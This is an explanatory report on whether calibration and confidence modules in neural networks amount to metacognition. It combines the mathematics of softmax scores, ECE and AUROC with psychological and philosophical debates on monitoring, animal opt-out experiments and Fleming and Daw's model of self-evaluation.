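# Do calibration and confidence modules in neural networks amount to metacognition?

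## What is a confidence module, and what do its scores measure?

A confidence module is the part of a neural network system that attaches to each answer a number or phrase for how likely the answer is to be correct. The answer, which may be a class, a sentence or an action, is the system's primary decision, and the number is its confidence. Engineers want the number because networks make mistakes, and the answer alone doesn't show when a mistake is likely. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) mentions two uses. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a hospital should pass a case to a doctor when its diagnostic network has low confidence.

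Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a mole as "melanoma, 92%". The score could mean that 92% of lesions that look like this one are malignant, which is a claim about the skin. It could also mean that the network's answer is right 92% of the time when its processing runs as it just did, which is a claim about the network. If the network simply picks the likelier class, the number is the same on both readings, so it is easy to treat the first claim as if it were the second. A forecaster who gives a 92% chance of rain is talking about the weather, not herself, and her forecast can be excellent without any self-examination.

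Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe metacognition as a loop of two processes: monitoring, which means assessing one's own processing (for example, judging how uncertain one is), and control, which means changing what one does because of that assessment (for example, switching strategy). They add that researchers on language models use the word loosely, often for any revision of a first draft, and rival definitions require much more. Whether a confidence module monitors anything depends first on where its score comes from.

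### How a network produces a percentage

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The photograph enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers that it receives by weights learned in training, sums them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The last layer produces one score for each class, and researchers call these scores logits. A logit has no natural unit and can be negative, so a function named the softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

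pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. If the mole yields logits of 3.00 for melanoma and 0.56 for benign, the exponentials are 20.09 and 1.75, and the probability of melanoma is 20.09 divided by their sum, or 0.92. The class with the largest logit is the primary decision. In the simplest arrangement, its probability is also the confidence. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, call this the maximum class probability and use it as the baseline that a better module has to outperform.

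The decision and the 92% both come from the same two logits. Only the difference between the logits matters, so adding 10 to both still gives 92%. Because the softmax must divide a total of 1 among the available classes, even a photograph of a teapot receives probabilities for melanoma and benign, perhaps with one much higher than the other. Corbière and colleagues count this among the known defects of softmax probabilities, which are a poor guide to whether an input resembles the training data.

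Still, there is some reason to expect the probabilities to be meaningful. Training adjusts the weights to lower the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Guo and colleagues note the standard result that this quantity is lowest on average only when the outputs match the true probabilities of the classes given the input. Real training falls short of that ideal, and they found large networks whose average confidence was well above their accuracy. The labels describe lesions, and nothing in this training procedure refers to the network's own reliability, so the unadjusted 92% is primarily an estimate about the lesion.

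A language model does the same thing with far more classes. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each run produces a logit for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The system selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, its probability is 0.45. Because long products become tiny, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the answer's log-probability, which in this example is −0.11 − 0.69 = −0.80. Researchers often divide the sum by the number of tokens so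 that long answers do not score lower merely for being long.

A log-probability measures how likely the model was to produce particular words, and words can be unlikely for different reasons. The model may not have learned the fact reliably, or it may have learned the fact but have many ways to phrase it. *Confidence over Time* (2026) raises a related problem with long chains of reasoning, where a single score combines tokens that carry the content with tokens that only serve the grammar.

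### Three families of module

The simplest kind of module rescales the logits that the network has already computed, using a formula whose constants an engineer sets on examples held out from training. The usual formula, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one constant. The skin-lesion classifier in *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) uses a constant of about 2.5, which would turn the 92% above into 73%.

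A confidence head is a small second network that takes activations from inside the first network and outputs a confidence score. Corbière and colleagues froze a trained image classifier, attached five new layers just before its final one, and trained these to output a single number between 0 and 1. The training target was the probability that the classifier had given to the true class, which tends to be low where the classifier errs. The classifier's answers stay the same. The new layers are trained only to predict how well the classifier will do, so their score is at least about the classifier rather than the skin.

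A third way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. The model then states its confidence in words, either in a phrase such as "I am 80 percent confident that..." (the example in *ConfTuner*, 2025) or by picking a category such as "almost certain". In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) call this explicit confidence, as opposed to the implicit confidence that an observer can compute from token probabilities. Verbal confidence is practical because most commercial systems give their users text but no logits. However, the model produces the words "80 percent" by the same softmax over its vocabulary as any other tokens, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the stated figure will match the probability of the answer it describes. For example, a model can produce an answer with a probability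 of 0.55 and then write "95%" after it.

Engineers also estimate confidence by asking a model the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. This requires more runs but no added component. It measures output consistency, which is how concentrated the model's probability is on one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

One system may have several of these devices, and they may disagree. *MelanomaNet* (2025), which describes another skin-lesion classifier, shows a melanoma that the network classified with 100% confidence but a separate uncertainty module flagged as uncertain. The module attributed nearly all of the uncertainty to ambiguity in the data rather than gaps in what the network had learned. The paper presents the two outputs as complementary. They may be, but a doctor who wants to know how sure the system is gets two answers, and she would need to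 know how each is produced before preferring one.

### Three ways of looking inside

Much of the evidence about where confidence comes from rests on experiments with activations, and three techniques recur.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a network's activations to see what information can be read from them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who trained probes separately from the network under study and compared its layers. A probe for confidence can be a single formula, as in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026): confidence = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are learned weights, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is also about the simplest possible confidence head, but an engineer would build it to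 get the score, while a researcher trains it to find out whether the score can be read from h.

Activation steering changes a network's activations while it runs. The researcher finds a direction in activation space that separates, for example, high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones, adds a multiple of that direction to the activations, and checks whether the output changes.

Activation patching goes further by overwriting some activations during one run with activations stored from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris" about the Colosseum, that activation was enough to account for the difference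 between the two answers.

Steering and patching change a network's activations, while a probe only reads them. This distinction matters for claims about self-monitoring, because a successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, but not that the network uses it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could decode confidence with probes at many points in a language model, including points where steering had no effect on the model's stated confidence. A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may be present in a form that a linear formula cannot extract.

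### Calibration and discrimination

Wherever a confidence value comes from, there are two quite different ways for it to be good. One is calibration. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Of the answers that carry 80% confidence, 80% must be right. No single answer can confirm or refute this, since the mole is malignant or it is not, and either outcome is compatible with 92%. Calibration is a property of collections. To measure it, researchers sort n answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

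ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

|Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

The other virtue is discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as one half. *SanSi* (2026) defines it over pairs in just this way. With R right answers and W wrong ones,

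AUROC = (1 / (R × W)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if right answer i has higher confidence than wrong answer j, ½ if they tie, and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose two systems each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right. System A assigns a confidence score of 0.7 to every answer. System B assigns 0.9 to 60 of its answers and 0.6 to the other 40.

| System | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
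|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 60 | 58 | 0.967 | 0.067 |
| B | 0.6 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

System A's ECE is 0. System B's is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, which is rather bad. The AUROC compares confidence across all 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, counting each tie as half. For System A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. For System B the right answer has the higher confidence in 58 × 28 = 1,624 pairs, the two tie in 58 × 2 + 12 × 28 = 452, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in the remaining 24. Its AUROC is therefore (1,624 + 226) / 2,100, or about 0.88.

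A clinic with time to recheck 40 of the 100 answers would prefer System B. If it rechecks the 40 answers that System B scored 0.6, it finds 28 of the 30 errors. System A gives every answer the same score, so the clinic would have to choose 40 at random, and would find 12 errors on average. System B's calibration is also easy to fix. Replacing its 0.9 scores with 0.967 and its 0.6 scores with 0.30 lowers the ECE to 0 and leaves the AUROC at 0.88. Changing System A's single score cannot help it separate correct answers from errors.

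Training can produce something close to System A. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares two ways of training confidence estimates for language models. When examples marked right or wrong were scarce, one of them kept a low ECE while its AUROC fell behind. According to the paper, this happened because the estimates had settled near the model's average accuracy. Steyvers and Peters show the opposite pattern in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.778 but was systematically too high.

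Both measures have limitations. ECE depends on the choice of bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions using five bins. Using ten bins for the same predictions gives about 0.18. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a hypothetical model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001 in 10,000 cases but whose AUROC is perfect, which would confuse anyone who reads the scores as probabilities. AUROC can also be high mainly because the questions are a mix of trivial and impossible ones, which are easy to tell apart. Psychologists have another measure, meta-d′, that takes task performance into account.

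A network's calibration can improve while its ability to tell diagnoses apart gets slightly worse. In *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, May, Caton and Dondio (2026) trained networks on a public collection of 33,126 images with about 55 benign lesions for every melanoma. When they randomly transformed part of the training images with a method named RandAugment, the ECE of one network fell from 0.0500 to 0.0205, but its ability to tell melanoma from benign lesions, measured on a scale built like the AUROC, fell from 0.881 to 0.866. (That scale measures how well the network separates the two diagnoses, which is a different task from separating right answers from wrong ones.) A program that ignored the images and output "benign, 98.2%" for every patient would be right 98.2% of the time on this collection. Its ECE would therefore be zero, better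 than that of any network in the study, but it would miss every melanoma. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that a classifier that ignores its input can reach a perfect ECE, even though its scores carry no information about whether any particular answer is right.

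## What would make a confidence signal metacognitive?

A confidence score can be well calibrated, or good at separating right answers from wrong ones, even if the network isn't monitoring anything. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about what else metacognition requires, and they have not agreed on a definition. Their examples were mostly people who cannot recall a name and monkeys that decline to answer.

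The research began with a puzzle about memory. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart reported that people who could not recall the answer to a general-information question could still judge whether they knew it. These judgments, called feelings of knowing, correlated with how well people later recognized the answer on a test. According to Koriat (1993), the standard finding is that such judgments predict better than chance but far from perfectly. The puzzle is that people seem to be monitoring something they cannot retrieve.

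John Flavell, a developmental psychologist, coined the word "metamemory" for Hart's findings and used "metacognition" in a 1979 article. According to Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, Flavell assumed that a feeling of knowing is a judgment about one's own knowledge. That would make it a metarepresentation, which is a representation of a representation as such. For example, "I believe that Helsinki is the capital of Finland" is about a belief rather than about Finland. Much of the later debate is about whether Flavell's assumption is part of the definition of metacognition or a theory that might be false.

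### Two levels and the traffic between them

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) leaves this question open. It divides cognition into an object level, which remembers or perceives, and a meta level, which oversees it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow back, which makes the object level start, continue or stop something. A student monitors her learning when she judges how well she has learned a word, and she controls it when she keeps studying until she judges that she knows the word as well as she expects the exam to require.

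Nelson and Narens also require that the meta level contain a model of the object level, while the object level has no model of the meta level. Two department chairs who tell each other about their departments exchange information, for example, but neither is "meta" to the other. Nelson and Narens also describe a "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but no control over it. A confidence score that a network computes but nothing uses would be spylike.

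On this view, poor monitoring is still monitoring. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own processes, and they study the distortions as an optics researcher would study those of a telescope. The distortions can be large. In one of their experiments, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, then recalled 49% of the items. In some early experiments, people saw number-word pairs only once, and their feelings of knowing were very consistent on retest but barely predicted what they would recognize.

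Shea's *Concept-metacognition* uses an even more inclusive definition, taken from Proust's 2013 book. It covers any capacity by which one subsystem evaluates or represents another in a context-sensitive way. Shea accepts that this includes some quite basic processes. For instance, when people judge an object's size by sight and touch together, the brain gives more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at the time, probably without their awareness.

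Shea asks whether people monitor their concepts in addition to their memories and perceptions. Someone who cracks a hazelnut and learns how it tastes will predict better if she stores the fact under "hazelnut" than under "physical object", and she may have some feeling for which of her concepts she can depend on. But he warns that behavior often fails to show whether such a feeling is at work. People gave up the concept of phlogiston sooner because they discovered that phlogiston does not exist, which is a fact about the world rather than about anyone's thinking. A judgment about the world can change behavior in the same way as a judgment about one's own mind, which makes the animal experiments hard to interpret.

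### Animals that decline to answer

In the best-known experiments of this kind, by J. David Smith and colleagues, a subject classifies a screen of lit pixels as dense or sparse. A correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one brings a penalty, usually a delay. A third key lets the subject skip the trial, which is worse than being right but better than being wrong. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, a commentary on Proust's book, Langland-Hassan notes that rhesus macaques and dolphins use this key adaptively, while capuchin monkeys and pigeons cannot or will not.

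A person who presses the opt-out key is presumably unsure, but a macaque may have learned only to press one key for dense screens, another for sparse screens and the opt-out key for screens in between. It may also have learned to press the opt-out key whenever its arm hesitates. In that case, Comstock (2019) argues in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, the animal is reading its bodily state and not its mental state. Comstock accepts such explanations for the early experiments, in which the animals had weeks of training with immediate rewards, but not for the later ones. Kornell, Son and Terrace, for example, tested whether monkeys that had learned to pick the longest of nine lines would also use the opt-out key sensibly on new kinds of problem. They did so immediately, which a rule about line lengths cannot explain. Even the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who doubts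 that these animals represent their own minds, endorses the critique of such associative explanations. He objects instead, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, that researchers conflate processes under executive control with processes that involve metarepresentation.

Robert Hampton, who has run such experiments, turned these worries into seven rules in 2009. Four concern the task. The animal must do something that researchers can score for accuracy, its performance must vary, it must have a second behavior that regulates the first, and this second behavior must improve its results. The other three rule out mechanisms. The animal must not simply pick the most attractive of the stimuli on display, respond to a cue in the environment, or respond to a cue in its own behavior such as hesitation.

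The psychologist Josef Perner objects that, even with all of these controls, the animal may be judging only that the trial is difficult, and making no judgment about itself. A sense of difficulty would carry over to new problems as well as a sense of uncertainty would. Difficulty depends on who is judging, but so does heat, and nobody thinks that "this room is hot" expresses metacognition. Langland-Hassan uses this objection to challenge Hampton's rules. If difficulty is a cue in the environment, the existing studies break the rules. If it isn't, someone has to explain why, since the heat of a room presumably is one.

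A trial can be difficult in two senses. The stimulus may be hard for everyone, as when two lines are nearly equal in length, and a researcher with a ruler could predict most of the errors. Or the trial may be difficult for one animal at one moment, because its attention wandered or its memory failed. An experiment by Adam Kepecs and colleagues helps to separate the two. Rats smelled a mixture of odors, chose a response according to the dominant one, and then had to wait several seconds for a reward, unless they gave up and started again. Even when the mixture was the same, the rats' willingness to wait differed between correct choices and errors, so the difficulty of the stimulus cannot explain the difference. Proust adds that about 20% of the neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether the choice was correct.

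Even so, the rats may not have made a second assessment. Smell is noisy, so the same mixture will give a clear impression on some trials and a faint one on others. A faint impression would make the rats both less accurate and less patient, so a single signal would produce both the choice and the confidence. The experiment, as Proust describes it, is compatible with this first-order account of confidence.

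Carruthers and J. Brendan Ritchie also questioned whether an uncertain animal feels bad about the prospect of being wrong or only about the prospect of missing a reward. Proust replies with a study by Zakrzewski and colleagues in which monkeys collected tokens for correct classifications and lost all of them after an error. Before classifying a screen, a monkey could cash in its tokens, but this delayed the task and the monkey still had to classify the screen afterwards. The monkeys often cashed in when they were uncertain. Dislike of a difficult stimulus does not explain this, because cashing in did not remove the stimulus. Proust concludes that the monkeys combined their uncertainty with the size of the stakes. Perner could still reply that they combined the difficulty of the trial, rather than their uncertainty, with the size of the stakes, and the behavior doesn't rule that out.

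### Evaluating an activity without representing it

Langland-Hassan reports that Perner and Carruthers both think metacognition requires applying concepts of mental states to one's own mind. On this view, a monkey without the concept of belief or knowledge cannot think that it does not know, so skipping trials does not show metacognition, however well the monkey chooses which ones to skip.

Proust thinks that this turns a theory into a definition. She distinguishes conceptual metacognition, which does rely on beliefs about oneself, from procedural metacognition, which relies on cues from the activity itself, such as how quickly an answer comes or how many alternatives a question brings to mind. In her essay *How does metacognition work?* she argues that the brain can use such cues to predict success without inspecting what its processing is about. The result is a feeling, such as one of knowing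 or uncertainty, that guides what the creature does next. The brain learns from experience which cues tend to go with success and adjusts its predictions.

Her best evidence comes from children. Balcomb and Gerken let three-year-olds skip items on a memory test, then later tested them on the skipped items too. The children did better on the items they had chosen to answer. Bernard, Proust and Clément found no correlation between how well three-year-olds used such an option and how well they did on false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue. A missing correlation is not strong evidence, since noisy tests can hide a real one. A study by Paulus, Proust and Sodian provides stronger evidence because it measured both reported confidence and looking time in the same children on the same trials. The children, aged about three and a half, reported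 no more confidence for items they remembered than for items they had forgotten. But when they had answered correctly, they looked longer at the smiling faces that stood for high confidence.

Langland-Hassan sympathizes with Proust's project but finds her defense incomplete. In Proust's model, one mechanism gathers evidence for answer A against answer B, and another adjusts how much evidence the creature should require, based on past successes and failures. The second mechanism can naturally be described as tracking confidence, but it could equally be described as tracking how difficult a question can be and still be worth answering. On that second description, it represents something about questions rather than about the creature. Langland-Hassan also objects to Proust's claim that feelings of this kind represent neural properties of the processing rather than its content. Her model is computational,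 so something other than a brain could run it, and the neural details would then be incidental.

Procedural metacognition may also be too broad a notion, a worry Carruthers shares. When a person swats a fly, her brain predicts the movement of her arm, compares the prediction with the result and corrects the error. If every process that monitors and calibrates another counts as metacognitive, then so does swatting a fly, and Carruthers says that such a broad notion is trivial. Proust answers that metacognition belongs to the whole agent, serves informational goals such as remembering something or finding it out, and produces conscious feelings that the agent can follow or ignore. The reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light would not qualify, because although it measures and controls something, its function is to protect the eye rather than to provide information.

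Langland-Hassan's own proposal starts from the familiar idea that a person usually finds out whether she believes it is raining by considering the weather, not her mind. Similarly, she could notice that a question is very difficult for her and conclude that she does not know the answer. An animal may have the sense of difficulty without the concepts needed to draw the conclusion. He adds that the sense of difficulty has to come from one's own attempt at the question, not from some objective standard. This seems to be the most useful reading of the opt-out experiments, because it keeps Perner's description of what the monkeys do and still explains why that behavior matters for metacognition.

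A signal could also fall between a bare sense of difficulty and a full thought about one's own mind. Philosophers writing about "model-free" metacognition suggest that curiosity or a failed memory search may involve a representation with the simple content *unknown*. They also suggest that decisions about mental effort rely on a signal of how heavily the brain's executive resources are engaged. Neither the representation nor the signal would require a theory of mind.

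### A regulator and a forgotten name

The inclusive definition covers even a slightly modified thermostat. An ordinary thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off, but doesn't monitor itself. If its thermometer is noisy, an engineer could add a circuit that measures how much recent readings have jittered and, when they jitter a lot, makes the thermostat average more readings before it switches the heater. One subsystem would then evaluate another and change how it works, according to circumstances, which satisfies Shea's definition. Nelson and Narens require a model of the object level, but a running estimate of the thermometer's noise is arguably a very simple model.

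Proust's reply about the pupil excludes the ordinary thermostat, whose function is to keep the room warm. It does not obviously exclude the added circuit, whose function is to improve the thermostat's information. She could still point out that the device is not an agent and has no feelings. Comstock would agree, since he thinks metacognition is conscious by definition and that research on "implicit metacognition" is research on cognition. But then whether a device has metacognition depends on agency and consciousness, and it is hard to say what would count as the agent in an image classifier, and even harder to say how to check it for feelings.

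The strict definition has trouble with the feeling of knowing, the phenomenon that started the field. People can often judge whether they know an answer faster than they can recall it, as quiz show contestants do when they press the buzzer. The judgment also doesn't seem to come from inspecting memory. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens report, a researcher briefly flashed the correct answer to people who had just failed to recall it. They then recalled it 28% of the time, against 10% after a flash of nonsense, but their average feeling of knowing was almost the same, 5.4 against 5.2. The new information had reached memory without affecting the feeling. Such feelings can also mislead. *Metacognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes hurried reasoners who overlook part of a problem and feel they are right because their answer came easily.

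All of this fits Proust's view that the feeling depends on cues, but other results fit her opponents' view better. Nelson and Gilispie had people study some word pairs until they had recalled them correctly once, and others until they had done so five times. Weeks later, the feeling of knowing for forgotten items depended more on how often people believed they had recalled an item than on how often they had. A belief about one's own past recalls is a belief about oneself, so at least part of the feeling seems to draw on conceptual self-knowledge. Perner and Carruthers can also argue that adults in these experiments apply mental concepts, because the researcher asks them whether they know the answer. The children are a more serious problem for the strict definition, because it implies that a three-year-old who skips the right questions but cannot yet say what she knows does not have metacognition.

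### Five tests

Neither definition settles whether a confidence module is metacognitive, but a researcher can apply several criteria from the dispute one at a time. The criteria come from the literature, though their selection and order are this report's own.

| Test | Question | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the signal separate right answers from wrong ones? | Hampton. Nelson and Narens measure it but count distorted monitoring as monitoring |
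| Independence | Does the signal add anything to the strength of the decision itself? | Proust, and Hampton in part, through his rule against mere competition between responses |
| Self-specificity | Does the signal depend on this system's processing, so that an outsider with the same inputs and answers would predict worse? | Hampton and Proust. Langland-Hassan requires that difficulty be judged through one's own attempt |
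| Use | Does the signal causally change what the system reports or does? | Nelson and Narens, as control, and Hampton |
| Self-representation | Does the system represent the signal as being about itself? | Perner and Carruthers. Proust rejects it |

AUROC is the natural measure of a confidence signal's accuracy, since poor calibration is often easy to repair. A signal that does poorly on this measure might still be an attempt at monitoring, like the judgments that Nelson and Narens compared to a fun-house mirror, but there would be little reason to believe it was related to the system's performance.

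The rats did not clearly pass the test of independence. Proust insists that the information needed to make a decision differs from the information used to assess one's uncertainty about it. A researcher can check this in a network by holding the strength of the decision constant. For example, if the confidence signal still tends to be higher for the correct labels among all the moles that a classifier labels "melanoma" with a probability of 0.92, the signal contains information that the probability does not.

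Psychologists have tested self-specificity under the name of privileged access. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) asked 106 people general-information questions, then had them rank the ones they had missed by how likely they were to recognize the answer. Observers who had watched them try made the same predictions about them, and so did judges who had never seen them. People's predictions about themselves were significantly better than the judges' predictions. The observers' predictions fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

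Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, set a person's own feeling of knowing against two other predictors. One was the average feeling of knowing among her peers, each judging their own memory. The other was the share of people who could recall the answer. The researchers scored each predictor with a measure called gamma,

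G = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of items that the predictor puts in the right order and D is the number that it puts in the wrong order. Gamma is 0 at chance and 1 when every pair is in the right order. If there are no ties, it converts to the AUROC by the formula (G + 1) / 2.

| Predictor of a person's later recognition | Mean gamma | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Her own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 0.64 |
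| Her peers' average feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| The share of people who recall the answer | 0.38 | 0.69 |

So people did know something about their own memories that their peers' feelings didn't reveal, but a table of recall rates, which show how hard each question was, predicted better than they did. When M. Calogero gave people these rates while they made their judgments, their gamma was 0.58. The rates alone scored 0.55, so the feeling of knowing could add very little. In another experiment, Leonesio found that a gamma of 0.28 fell to 0.01 after he accounted for item difficulty. Perner's suspicion about monkeys may therefore apply to people too, since much of what looks like knowledge of one's own memory could be knowledge of which questions are hard. It would also be unreasonable to require a network to predict its own errors better than every outsider. An outsider with statistics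 on thousands of similar questions may predict them better even if the network has some privileged access, so the fair comparison is with an outsider that has only the same inputs and answers.

To show that a system uses its confidence signal, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether the system's behavior changes. Activation steering and patching are suited to this. Observing that the system hedges or declines more often when its confidence is low isn't enough, because a weak decision could cause both the low confidence and the hedging. The case is less clear when an engineer writes a rule that sends every mole with a confidence score below 0.6 to a doctor. The score then affects what happens to the patient, but the rule is outside the network, so whether the system passes the test depends on whether the rule counts as part of it.

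Self-representation is the hardest to test, partly because it comes in degrees. In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) describe a higher-order representation as one about a first-order representation, for example about how noisy it is. They hold that representation requires more than statistical correlation, so a signal that merely rises and falls with a system's errors would not be enough. They also suggest that a system needs a benchmark for judging whether its present uncertainty is large or small compared with what it usually experiences. A system could meet these conditions without having the concept of knowledge that Perner and Carruthers require. Langland-Hassan observes that no nonverbal experiment seems to test specifically for conceptual self-knowledge. Verbal tests do not help much with a language model, because it has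 learned from text in which people often write "I'm not sure" and can produce the phrase whether or not it represents anything about itself.

The thermostat with the extra circuit does surprisingly well on these tests. Its jitter signal is accurate if noisy readings cause wrong decisions, and it is independent of how far the measured temperature is from the target. The signal is arguably self-specific, since the jitter comes from the device's own thermometer and not from the room, and it affects when the heater switches on. Only self-representation is clearly missing. To deny that the thermostat is metacognitive, one has to require either some form of self-representation or something outside the five tests, such as consciousness or a much richer model of the system's own processing.

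## How does judging a decision differ from reading off its strength?

Suppose a doctor looks at a mole, diagnoses melanoma, and is then asked how likely she is to be right. She could answer from the impression that produced the diagnosis, with high confidence if it was strong and low if it was faint. Or a colleague could answer after hearing her diagnosis and examining the mole himself. The colleague may conclude that she is wrong, but she can't reach that conclusion herself if she has only the impression she already acted on. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, argue that a single brain can do what both the doctor and the colleague do, and their model expresses the test of independence mathematically.

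### Three models of confidence

The world is in one of two equally common states, d = +1 (say, malignant) or d = −1 (benign). The decision signal, X_act, is the internal evidence that determines the choice, and it equals d plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_act. The choice, a, is +1 if X_act is above zero and −1 otherwise. The confidence signal, X_conf, is the evidence behind the confidence judgment and has its own noise, with standard deviation σ_conf. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the noise in the two signals varies together. In every model, confidence is the probability that the choice matches the true state, given X_conf and the choice.

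The first-order model uses one signal for both purposes, so X_conf = X_act = X. For a given X, the heights of the two bell curves are proportional to exp(−(X − 1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(X + 1)²/2σ²). Their ratio is exp(2X/σ²), and with equal priors Bayes' rule gives

P(d = +1 | X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X/σ²))

With unit noise, the observer chooses +1 when X = 1 and −1 when X = −1, in both cases with confidence 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Because her choice always follows the sign of X, her confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X|/σ²)), which cannot fall below 0.5. This formula is the softmax for two classes whose logits differ by 2X/σ², so a two-class network that reports its larger softmax probability as its confidence is a first-order observer.

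In the post-decisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice, and confidence depends on the total, X_conf = X_act + X_new. If the new evidence is as noisy as the old, the total has mean 2d and variance 2σ². Because the mean and variance both double, the formula keeps its form, with X_conf in place of X. Suppose an observer chose +1 because X_act was 1, and then receives X_new = −1.5. Her total is −0.5, so her confidence in her choice is 1 / (1 + e¹), or 0.27, and she would change her mind if she could.

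The second-order model is the colleague's position. The part of the system that judges confidence has no access to X_act. It has X_conf and the choice, and it treats the choice as a clue to what X_act must have been:

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The first factor is what the confidence signal indicates about the world. The second is the probability that the system would make this choice if the world were in state d. For a choice of +1, this probability is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m = d + ρ(σ_act/σ_conf)(X_conf − d) and s = σ_act√(1 − ρ²). If the signals are uncorrelated and σ_act is 1, it reduces to the chance of choosing +1 in each state, which is 0.841 when the state is +1 and 0.159 when it is −1.

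Now take an observer with unit noise in both signals and no correlation, who chose +1 but has X_conf = −1.

| | True state +1 | True state −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given X_conf = −1 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Chance of choosing +1 in that state | 0.841 | 0.159 |
| Product | 0.100 | 0.140 |

Her confidence is 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.140), or about 0.42, so she thinks she is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. X_conf alone would have put the probability of +1 at 0.12, but her usual accuracy of 84% counts in favor of her choice. If X_conf were 0, it would carry no information, and her confidence would equal her usual accuracy, 0.84.

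### What it takes to suspect an error

This observer suspects an error whenever X_conf points against her choice by more than 0.83. That happens after 57% of her wrong choices and 3% of her right ones, so about three in four of her suspicions are correct. If the correlation rises to 0.6, she catches about 30% of her errors, because a signal that shares the decision's noise tends to be wrong when the decision is. At a correlation of 1 with equal noise, the second-order model becomes the first-order model and she catches none. Fleming and Daw use this to explain why some patients lack insight. Someone whose two signals are too strongly correlated could perform normally and still fail to notice mistakes.

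But a correlation below 1 doesn't guarantee that the confidence signal contains anything new. Suppose X_conf is a blurred copy of X_act, as it might be if one brain area or added network read another's activity imperfectly. If the blurring doubles the standard deviation, the correlation is only 0.5, but the copy contains nothing about the mole that the original lacked. An observer who knows this should never suspect an error in a two-way choice. If she chose +1, the original was above zero, and every value above zero favors +1, whatever the copy indicates. In the model's formula, with σ_act = 1, σ_conf = 2 and ρ = 0.5, even an X_conf of −4 leaves her confidence in +1 at 0.71.

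Independence therefore requires information beyond the strength of the decision, and occasional disagreement between the two signals is not enough to show it. In a two-way choice, one sign of such information is that the system flags some of its choices as errors and most of those choices are in fact wrong. A system that treats a noisy copy of the decision signal as new evidence could also flag errors, but most of the choices it flagged would be correct.

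The colleague passes this test even though he is a different person from the doctor. Fleming and Daw say that their second-order computation is equivalent to inferring another actor's performance. Independence is therefore separate from self-specificity and self-representation, and a system could have it without any notion that the choice was its own.

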